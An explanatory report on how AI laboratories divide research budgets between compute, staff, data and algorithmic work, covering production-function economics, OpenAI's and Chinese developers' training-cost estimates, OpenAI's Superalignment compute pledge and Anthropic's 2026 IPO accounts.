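# How AI research budgets are split between compute, researchers, data and algorithmic work

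## The inputs to AI research and the economics of choosing between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of making AI models more capable, or cheaper to build and run. University groups and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay mainly for computing power, for the researchers and engineers who use it, and for data. How they divide their budgets between these inputs determines which experiments they can run and how large a model they can train. It also bears on how much AI progress would slow if computing power, or any other input, became harder to get.

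Economists study choices of this kind in every industry, and much recent writing on AI research borrows their tools.

### What a laboratory buys

Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips, chiefly the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A laboratory can own chips, lease them, or rent time on someone else's machines, including a competitor's. In May 2026, SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at the Colossus II data centre while charging Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for capacity there and at a sister site, according to a company filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

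Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. To price compute, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, multiply a chip's speed in FLOP per second by the 3,600 seconds in an hour and divide by the hourly rent. A hypothetical chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour would supply 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Real programs get less, because chips rarely run at full speed.

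Most of these operations go into training runs. A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During a training run, the computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the parameters slightly. The FLOP total grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. The final training run produces the version that the laboratory releases. Experiments are usually training runs too. Researchers train a small model, or change one setting in a larger one, to see whether an idea helps and how the benefit varies with scale.

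The same machines can also run finished models for customers. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on the same families of chips, though it matches each job to the hardware best suited to it. Its IPO prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and states that customer demand exceeds supply. An hour of chip time used for an experiment is therefore an hour unavailable to paying customers. Outsiders rarely see how a company divides compute between research and customers. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, although its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting three things to the public, including the allocation of compute.

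Researchers are harder to count than chips. Whitfill and Wu worked from headcounts that did not separate researchers from operations and product staff, and they estimated pay from company accounts, job postings and salary websites. Researchers supply research labour, meaning the thinking, coding and judgement that go into a project. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now supply some of this labour too, so part of the compute budget pays for labour. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper on how far AI can speed up its own development, found no public data on how much laboratories spend on compute for research labour.

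Spending on data is the least documented of the inputs. Data includes text and images from the web, examples and ratings that people are paid to write, and practice environments in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Companies such as Surge AI and Scale AI sell some of it. Cunningham and colleagues found few estimates of what laboratories spend. Counting only purchased data would understate the cost, since laboratories also use staff time to filter data and compute to generate it.

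The remaining input is algorithmic progress, which includes better training methods, better model designs and faster code. People and experiments produce it together, and no supplier sells it in finished form. Its usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for which better algorithms cut the training time needed to match its performance at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. "Effective compute" is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory can increase it either by buying chips or by paying for research that gets better performance from the same chips.

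### A production function for research

A production function is a formula that gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs. For algorithmic research, Whitfill and Wu use two formulas, one inside the other. The outer one describes how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, improves:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

Here K is experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas, L is research labour, and F combines them into a single quantity of research effort. The constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent φ determines how past progress affects further progress. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for crowding, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping on toes". Parallel teams duplicate one another's work, so doubling research effort less than doubles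 the rate of progress.

Some models put labour alone where F stands. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, does so for simplicity and warns of the cost: if better algorithms also depend on experiments, a labour-only model exaggerates what a surge of AI researchers could achieve. Hence the interest in F, which most authors write in a form with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

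F = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of compute relative to labour. Doubling both inputs doubles F. The most important parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and one can replace the other fairly easily. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits F. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^α L^(1−α), and as σ approaches zero, the inputs become useful only in fixed proportions. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, cites estimates of σ from 0.5 to 0.7 for capital and labour in the United States, with the caution that they concern traditional capital and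 not AI.

The effect of adding labour depends heavily on σ. If α is one half and compute and labour both start at one unit, research effort F is 1. Multiplying labour by ten while holding compute fixed raises F to 4.3 at σ = 2, to 3.2 at σ = 1, and to only 1.8 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, no amount of further labour can raise F above 2.

Both sides have plausible arguments. Whitfill and Wu point out that more thinking can save compute, because careful researchers choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test an idea in a large run, which no amount of thinking can replace.

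The two-input function is a deliberate simplification. Whitfill and Wu call K "research compute" and count the compute for training the models themselves separately. The term can also mean all the compute used to develop models, including final training runs, in which case K is only the experimental part. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves a full account of compute's roles to later work.

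### The cheapest mix

Suppose a laboratory wants a certain amount of research effort for the least money. It pays a wage w for each unit of labour and a price r for each unit of compute, so its bill is wL + rK. If the last dollar spent on compute added more research than the last dollar spent on wages, the laboratory could move a dollar from wages to compute and come out ahead. At the cheapest mix no such gain is left:

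(∂F/∂K)/r = (∂F/∂L)/w

The symbol ∂F/∂K stands for the research that one more unit of compute would add, and ∂F/∂L for the same with labour. In the CES function these are αK^(ρ−1)F^(1−ρ) and (1−α)L^(ρ−1)F^(1−ρ). Dividing one by the other removes F:

(α/(1−α)) × (K/L)^(ρ−1) = r/w

Because 1−ρ equals 1/σ, a rearrangement gives the rule:

K/L = (α/(1−α))^σ × (w/r)^σ

In words, the amount of compute per unit of labour is proportional to the relative price of labour, raised to the power σ. In logarithms it is a straight line, ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant. That makes σ measurable in principle: collect wages, chip prices, headcounts and compute for several laboratories and years, and σ is the slope. (Whitfill and Wu did this with four companies and obtained about 2.6 from one version of the model and roughly zero from another.)

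Multiplying both sides of the same rule by r/w shows that the ratio of compute spending to wage spending is proportional to (w/r)^(σ−1). Cheaper compute therefore raises compute's share of the budget if σ is greater than 1 and lowers it if σ is less than 1. The table shows the result when the price of compute halves relative to wages, for a laboratory that initially spent equal amounts on compute and wages.

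| σ | Compute per unit of labour | Compute bill relative to wage bill | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times the old level | 0.7 times the old level | falls from 50% to 41% |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | stays at 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times | rises from 50% to 67% |

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year on compute and $100 million on staff. The price of compute then halves, and the laboratory keeps the same staff at the same pay. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, it buys about 1.4 times as much compute and its compute bill falls to $71 million. If σ is 2, it buys four times as much and the bill rises to $200 million, which is two thirds of its combined spending on compute and staff.

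So a rising compute share does not by itself show that compute is replacing people. It may not even show that the two are substitutes, because the relevant price may be that of an experiment rather than a FLOP. Whitfill and Wu's alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models have grown so fast that, on their figures, the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages even as the cost of a FLOP fell steeply. For example, if the price of a FLOP halves but a useful experiment needs four times as many FLOPs, each experiment costs twice as much. With an elasticity of substitution between experiments and labour of σ = 0.5, the laboratory then runs about 30% fewer experiments per researcher but spends 1.4 times as much on them relative to wages. Compute's share rises because experiments have become more expensive and researchers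 cannot easily replace them. From the budget alone, an observer could not tell this laboratory from one in which compute and labour are easy substitutes.

### Budget share, marginal value and bottleneck

Each input raises three separate questions: what share of the money goes to it, what one more unit of it would add, and whether progress would stop without it. People often answer one of these questions with evidence about another.

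Cunningham and colleagues prove that if a laboratory minimises its costs, and doubling every input doubles research effort, then each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. If a laboratory spends 70% of its budget on compute and 30% on wages, 10% more compute would add about 7% to research effort and 10% more labour about 3%. But the extra compute would also cost 7% of the budget and the extra labour 3%, so both add the same amount per dollar, as cost minimisation requires. A large compute share is therefore no reason to favour or avoid compute when spending the next dollar. If managers misjudged the mix or could not get the one they wanted, the equality fails, and the shares reflect only what the managers believed.

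Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Giving teams random amounts of each would be a better test, but an expensive one. The survey is cheap, but it requires managers to judge small differences. In the equal-weights example above, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 46% at σ = 2. A manager who can estimate only to the nearest 25 percentage points could hardly tell the two cases apart, and crowding among the researchers would make the answers even harder to interpret.

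Bottlenecks show up when inputs change by a lot, so little can be learned about them from today's budget shares. Both laboratories in that example start with half their money on labour, and in both a further 1% of labour adds 0.5% to research effort. If labour grows tenfold while compute stays fixed, another 1% of labour adds 0.76% at σ = 2 but only 0.09% at σ = 0.5. Removing all the compute instead leaves a quarter of the original effort at σ = 2 and nothing at σ = 1 or below.

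Progress continues even with a hard bottleneck in F. If compute stops growing and σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, but constant effort still produces improvements every year. With φ below 1, algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. "Compute is a bottleneck" can mean either that research would halt without chips, which is true of nearly all machine learning, or that extra researchers would add little unless compute also grew, which is disputed.

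Besides compute for experiments, Cunningham and colleagues consider other possible bottlenecks: human labour, the compute that runs AI agents, the compute for training, and high-quality data. Human labour could be a bottleneck if agents help with most of a project but lack the taste to choose a good one. They note that several authors expect data shortages, but earlier work by Ho and others found that most algorithmic progress makes a laboratory's existing data go further.

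### Delays in buying and hiring

The cost-minimising rule assumes that a laboratory can buy any quantity of either input at today's prices. In practice, laboratories order computing capacity long before they know which experiments will matter. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its supply contracts run from one to 20 years, and it has reserved further capacity that should become available in 2028–2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report in Fortune. The company's amended filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, of which less than a tenth falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, by the figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Reuters found that about 80% of an earlier,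 smaller total was either non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

Some compute deals involve shorter commitments. Either side can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the filing, describes short-term compute that Anthropic buys at a higher price when demand exceeds its long-term capacity.

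Once a laboratory has committed to paying for chips, the contract price is no longer the right value of r for its daily decisions, because it owes that money whether or not it uses them. The relevant cost of an experiment is its opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the chips during that time. This is close to zero when capacity is idle and can exceed the rent when customers are waiting for it. Anthropic was short of capacity in April 2026. Growth in consumer use had made its service less reliable at peak hours, and a new agreement with Amazon would bring meaningful relief only over the following three months.

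Hiring also involves delays, because a laboratory has to find people and persuade them to move, and new staff need time to learn its code and habits before they add much. Even so, laboratories have hired quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025. At that rate, at least half the staff at the end of any year have been there for less than twelve months, so headcount overstates the amount of experienced labour.

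These lags complicate attempts to estimate σ from the accounts. Compute per researcher in a given year reflects chip orders placed a year or more earlier, based on forecasts made then of prices, revenue and hiring. When a large data centre opens, compute's share of spending can jump within a quarter, even if managers value researchers as much as before.

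## OpenAI: dividing research compute between experiments, final training runs and teams

In 2024 OpenAI owned very little computing hardware and rented what it needed from cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, so its rental bills cover almost all the computing its researchers and customers used. Epoch AI estimated these bills at about $7 billion, based on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024. About $5 billion of this went to research, and only about $500 million to the final training runs of the models OpenAI released.

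### How the 2024 estimate works

The press reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for customers) and $1 billion for "research compute amortization". Amortisation spreads a cost over the years in which the purchase is useful, so a charge of $1 billion in 2024 can reflect a larger outlay. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and counted $2 billion. Outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion of research compute, including final training runs.

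The $500 million came from a separate calculation for GPT-4.5, a very large language model that OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI knew more about the machines used to train it than about the number of operations. Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate suggested a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The run probably lasted between 90 and 165 days, and an hour on one chip cost $1.50 to $3. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, gives a cost of $390 million. Using the lowest value in each range gives $130 million, and using the highest gives $1.2 billion.

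For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into chip-hours. It put GPT-4o, the main ChatGPT model of 2024, at 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, would need about 20 million chip-hours on chips that have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieve 30% of it. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $40 million. Some ranges are far wider, such as the one for Sora Turbo, a video generator, which spans a factor of 100. This uncertainty has little effect on the total because GPT-4.5 accounts for most of it. Models come out some months after they are trained, so Epoch AI matched 2024 spending to models released up to the end of March 2025.

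Subtracting $500 million from $5 billion leaves $4.5 billion. That money paid for small trial runs before a big one, synthetic data (training examples that a model generates), basic research, and models that OpenAI trained but never released. Because the $4.5 billion is a remainder, any error in the other figures changes it. Some of it may not have been spent on compute, because *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* describes the $3 billion as the expected cost of "training models and data".

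Final runs remain a small part of research compute under fairly different assumptions. Amortising over one year would put research compute at $4 billion and the final runs' share at 12%, while amortising over four years would give $7 billion and 7%. The cost estimate for GPT-4.5 could be a bigger source of error. If that model cost $1.2 billion and the rest another $100 million, the share would be 26%, still a minority.

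The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, so they are not final accounts. Audited accounts leaked in 2026. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the blogger Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times independently verified them. According to TechSpot, they show $7.81 billion in research and development expenses for 2024. That total includes costs other than compute, so it is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion but does not confirm it.

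Shares of spending also differ from shares of computation. Chips sit idle between experiments, and jobs crash and need debugging, while engineers try to keep final runs going steadily. If experiments performed half as many operations per dollar as final runs, final runs with 10% of the spending would have performed about 18% of the operations.

### Two figures for research compute, and the ratio of pay to compute

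The investor documents also list $700 million for salaries in 2024, according to TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position*. This suggests that OpenAI spent 70 cents on salaries for each dollar of research compute if we use the $1 billion compute figure from the press reports, or 14 cents if we use Epoch AI's $5 billion.

Most of the gap comes from the $3 billion for training, which the press reports listed separately and Epoch AI included. The rest comes from the amortisation assumption. The pay figure is also uncertain, because it leaves out shares and options, a large part of pay at AI companies, and covers sales and office staff as well as researchers. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* relays an estimate from The Information, a technology news site, of $1.5 billion for 1,500 employees with equity included, which the site called a "guesstimate". The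 table shows the ratio for each combination.

| Compute counted for 2024 | Pay ÷ compute, salaries of $0.7 billion | Pay ÷ compute, staff cost of $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion: the amortisation charge alone | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| $2 billion: the same item as a two-year outlay | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| $4 billion: training plus the amortisation charge | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| $5 billion: training plus the two-year outlay | 0.14 | 0.30 |

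The bottom row of the table is the best available estimate of how OpenAI divided its research budget because it includes final training runs, which researchers work on as well as experiments. The production function for algorithmic research excludes final runs, and removing them leaves $4.5 billion and raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.16, a small change compared with the others in the table.

The choice matters a lot when estimating an input's value from its budget share. Salaries are 41% of the combined bill in the top row and 12% in the bottom row. If OpenAI's mix of inputs was the cheapest one, 10% more labour would have added about 4% to research effort in the first case and about 1% in the second.

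An estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, is in principle less sensitive to overstated compute. Overstating compute by the same factor every year shifts ln(K/L) by a constant and leaves the slope, σ, unchanged. A factor that changes over time can bias the estimate, for example if a company devotes a growing share of its compute to experiments while the estimate assumes a fixed share.

### MiniMax, Z.ai and the meaning of a "training cost"

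OpenAI's 10% could have been peculiar to that company and year. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models the two companies released.

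| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The Chinese companies' research bills are more certain than OpenAI's because they come from listing documents, but the shares spent on final training runs are still uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share would be about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 24%. That figure is slightly too low, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments behind them in the total. Z.ai's bill covers only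 computing services bought from other companies, so the true total is larger and the share probably smaller. Denain and Wu used the same chip price assumptions for both Chinese companies, so an error in those assumptions would move both shares in the same direction.

When a developer or newspaper gives a model's "training cost", it usually means the cost of the final run, as with the much-quoted figure from the Chinese company DeepSeek for its V3 model. If final runs took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI in 2024, a $100 million final run would correspond to about $1 billion of research compute. The figure would be about $440 million at MiniMax's share and about $810 million at Z.ai's. These ratios describe a company's whole year and cannot be used to estimate the cost of a single model, because an experiment that fails for one model may guide later ones, and some research never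 leads to a release.

Because the final run is only part of the cost of development, a follower can also reproduce a result for much less than the original developer spent. Suppose a laboratory tests ten ideas at $50 million each, finds that one works, and uses it in a final run of $100 million, spending $600 million in total. A competitor that learns which idea worked can test it once and train its own model for $150 million, even if its chips and engineers are no better. Competitors learn some of what works from papers and rumours, and sometimes they only need to know that a result is possible. They can also study a model's behaviour to infer how its developer built it, or train on its output, which is called distillation.

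If followers save on experiments in this way, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Denain and Wu add that Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's, does not clearly fit. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error ranges, so they cannot confirm or refute the prediction. A follower that saves $450 million by avoiding experiments that failed for others might also spend the money on experiments of its own, in which case its share would resemble the leader's even though it had copied a great deal.

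### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: a bigger run or a better method

Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the last. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which came out only months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Language models are trained in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples. Post-training adapts it for particular uses, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training "reasoning"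 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

Epoch AI gives the example of a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million. If both steps bring the same improvement, a dollar buys about 100 times as much improvement in post-training, and a laboratory looking for the cheapest mix should move money there until the advantage disappears. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match the old performance with a tenth of the pre-training, so a run costing about $22 million could match one costing $202 million. The dollar amounts are only illustrative, and Epoch AI's 2024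 ranges imply about twice as much for GPT-4.5. The estimate of a tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

More efficient methods do not explain why OpenAI used less compute in total, because it could have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5 or kept post-training a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. According to Epoch AI, nobody yet knew how to do post-training well at such a scale. Reinforcement learning requires the model to produce many long attempts at each task, which takes more time and compute when the model is large. Each change to the method needs testing, and the tasks and scoring systems take time to design. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming and customers had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

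So OpenAI improved the method on a smaller model and released that model. Its total development compute probably still rose. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's research compute would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, an increase many times larger than any saving on the final run. GPT-5's final run is therefore a poor guide to OpenAI's overall spending on research compute.

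This account of OpenAI's motives is an inference from the timing and the economics. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users, and that alone might explain OpenAI's choice. Epoch AI gives this explanation less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

The advantage of post-training could not last at such a pace. By one estimate, its compute grows tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would draw level after eight months, and tripling it again would then take as much compute as tripling pre-training. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI forecast in September 2025, a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. The other reason was that OpenAI was about to bring many new chips into service. The forecast could fail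 if high-quality text or good reinforcement learning tasks ran short. The comparison is also becoming harder to define, because when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's training belongs in the smaller one's total.

### Compute spending up to 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that it expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports that it spent about $30 million in 2017, which implies average growth of about 2.3-fold a year over nine years. The planned increase for 2026 was steeper, to about three times the $16 billion that media reports gave for cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Reuters'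 *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter for a target of roughly $600 billion through 2030.

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100 chips, a roughly fourfold increase each year.

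Research's share of OpenAI's compute spending fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. Half of the 2025 total of $16 billion is $8 billion, somewhat less than the $9 billion OpenAI had projected for research. The leaked accounts suggest a higher sum. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published on Where's Your Ed At, Zitron reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025 and $6.05 billion for "cost of revenue", which is mostly the cost of serving customers. If both payments were entirely for compute, research accounted for 64% of the total. Zitron believes the larger payment was mostly for training, but the "research and development" label does not confirm this.

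In both versions, spending on research compute grew by billions of dollars, but its share fell because customer use grew faster. The balance was different at Anthropic, where at most 27% of compute served customers in the first half of 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware calculation based on the company's accounts. OpenAI has not disclosed what fraction of its $50 billion will go to research, including the AI agents that now do some of that work. If half did, research would get $25 billion, five times the 2024 figure.

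### The Superalignment pledge

A research team inside a company usually cannot rent more chips out of its own salary budget. Managers ration compute, and teams compete for it. OpenAI's dispute over a promise to its safety researchers shows this process unusually clearly.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date", spread over four years. It called the team its chief bet in basic research and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

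The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining 25 or so members. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got its compute from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reset each quarter. Teams could ask for extra "flex" compute between resets, but management routinely turned Superalignment down. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

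All six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Leike's public statement that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" supports their account. OODA Loop carries a similar story from a team member, who may have been one of Kahn's sources. The six disagreed about the cause. Five said access had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. The team had then lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its allocation. The other source said the problems had existed from the start.

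According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Suppose that "secured to date" meant about as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the equivalent of 103,000 H100s. A fifth of that is 20,600 chips, which at $2 an hour each would cost about $360 million a year, or $14 million for each of 25 team members. At 5% a year, it would be $90 million, or $3.6 million each. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 came to about $3.3 million per employee, if The Information's headcount is right. On the 5% reading, the pledge would therefore have given the team little more per person than the company average, although that average includes employees who don't work on training runs. If "secured" also covered capacity on order in July 2023, these estimates of the pledge are too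 low.

That summer, five senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what the real percentage was (*Letter to OpenAI*, from Senator Brian Schatz's office). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman wrote in a post the next day that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*).

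OpenAI's reply and the sources' complaint can both be accurate. The announcement mentioned other teams, and a four-year commitment made in July 2023 runs until July 2027, so giving one team too little compute in the first year would not by itself break it. But the announcement was about controlling superintelligent systems, while "safety efforts" is much broader and could include routine testing of products before release. A company could meet the broader target by counting work it would have done anyway.

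Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date". This omission matters more than the choice of team because OpenAI's fleet has been growing fourfold a year. Under the same assumption about the 2023 fleet, 20,600 chips would be 5% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025. A fifth of the fleet at the end of 2025 would be about 350,000 chips, 17 times as many.

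## Anthropic and Meta: spending on compute against spending on staff

Anthropic published its own figures when it sold shares to the public, whereas outsiders had to reconstruct OpenAI's division between compute and pay from leaked documents. The first version of Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from 26 October 2026. The company amended it several times, adding third-quarter results on 2 November, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November. The shares began trading two days later, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The filings contain the first detailed public accounts of a large American AI laboratory that does not belong to a bigger company. The interim figures for 2026 are unaudited.

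### Compute in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, of which $7.33 billion went to compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent more than that in the first half of 2026, and still more in the third quarter alone, when it spent $9.86 billion according to Sacra, an investment research site.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Operating expenses | Compute's share |
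|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | $12.65 billion | 58% |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $16.98 billion | 53% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.86 billion | $17.52 billion | 56% |

Anthropic's operating expenses for the half-year are its revenue of $16.29 billion plus its operating loss of $0.69 billion. They exclude a $72 billion accounting charge, which arose mainly because the company's convertible notes gained value as the company's value rose.

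Compute's share of the total barely moved, but the total includes the cost of serving customers and selling to them. Tom's Hardware estimated how much of the $8.95 billion went to research. It assumed that paying customers used at most $2.38 billion, the reported cost of revenue, and that free access to Claude used up to $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The $2.38 billion comes from the accounts, but the $640 million and the $5.93 billion are estimates. The $5.93 billion also includes an unknown amount for AI agents that do staff work, some of it outside research.

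By the same method, research and internal use accounted for $1.20 billion, or 51%, of compute spending in the first half of 2025. Over the next year, that spending rose almost fivefold while the cost of serving customers rose 2.3-fold, so research and internal use became a larger share of compute. At OpenAI, research's share of compute fell between 2024 and 2025.

### Staff costs and unrecorded share awards

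Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi. It recorded $2.2 billion in stock pay (shares or options) in the first half of the year, up from $286 million a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit. Dividing that by the September headcount gives about $415,000 per person for six months, excluding cash salary. The average was higher if the company had fewer employees in the spring.

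The accounts leave out most of the shares that Anthropic has promised its staff. It pays staff largely in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees receive once certain conditions are met. For most of these units, the employee has to stay, usually for four years, and the company has to list its shares. Accounting rules let a company record no expense for such units until a listing is probable, and a listing does not count as probable until it happens. Anthropic therefore recorded no expense for them up to the end of June, even though employees were already working to earn them.

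If the listing had closed on 30 June, Anthropic would have immediately recorded a further $2.9 billion in expense for staff awards. Some of that was for work in earlier periods, so including all of it in the first half of 2026 would overstate labour cost for the half-year, while leaving it all out would understate it. Anthropic will record another $23.7 billion for the same kind of award over a weighted average of 2.1 years, and $3.1 billion for other awards over 1.3 years. Those two amounts average very roughly $14 billion a year, more than a year of its research compute would cost at the early-2026 rate.

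Even these amounts may understate what the awards are worth to the people who hold them, because companies generally expense a restricted share at its value on the day they grant it. If an employee received a share when it was worth $20, the expense stays at $20 even though Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83. A rival that wants to hire this employee has to replace $83 per share.

The closest available figure to a total for research alone is the research and development expense, which was $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, according to a chart from the trade magazine R&D World shown beside Buntz (2026), *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*. Subtracting the estimated $5.93 billion of compute leaves at most $3.81 billion for researchers' pay, purchased data and everything else. Compute was therefore at least 61% of the expense, which leaves at most 39% for staff.

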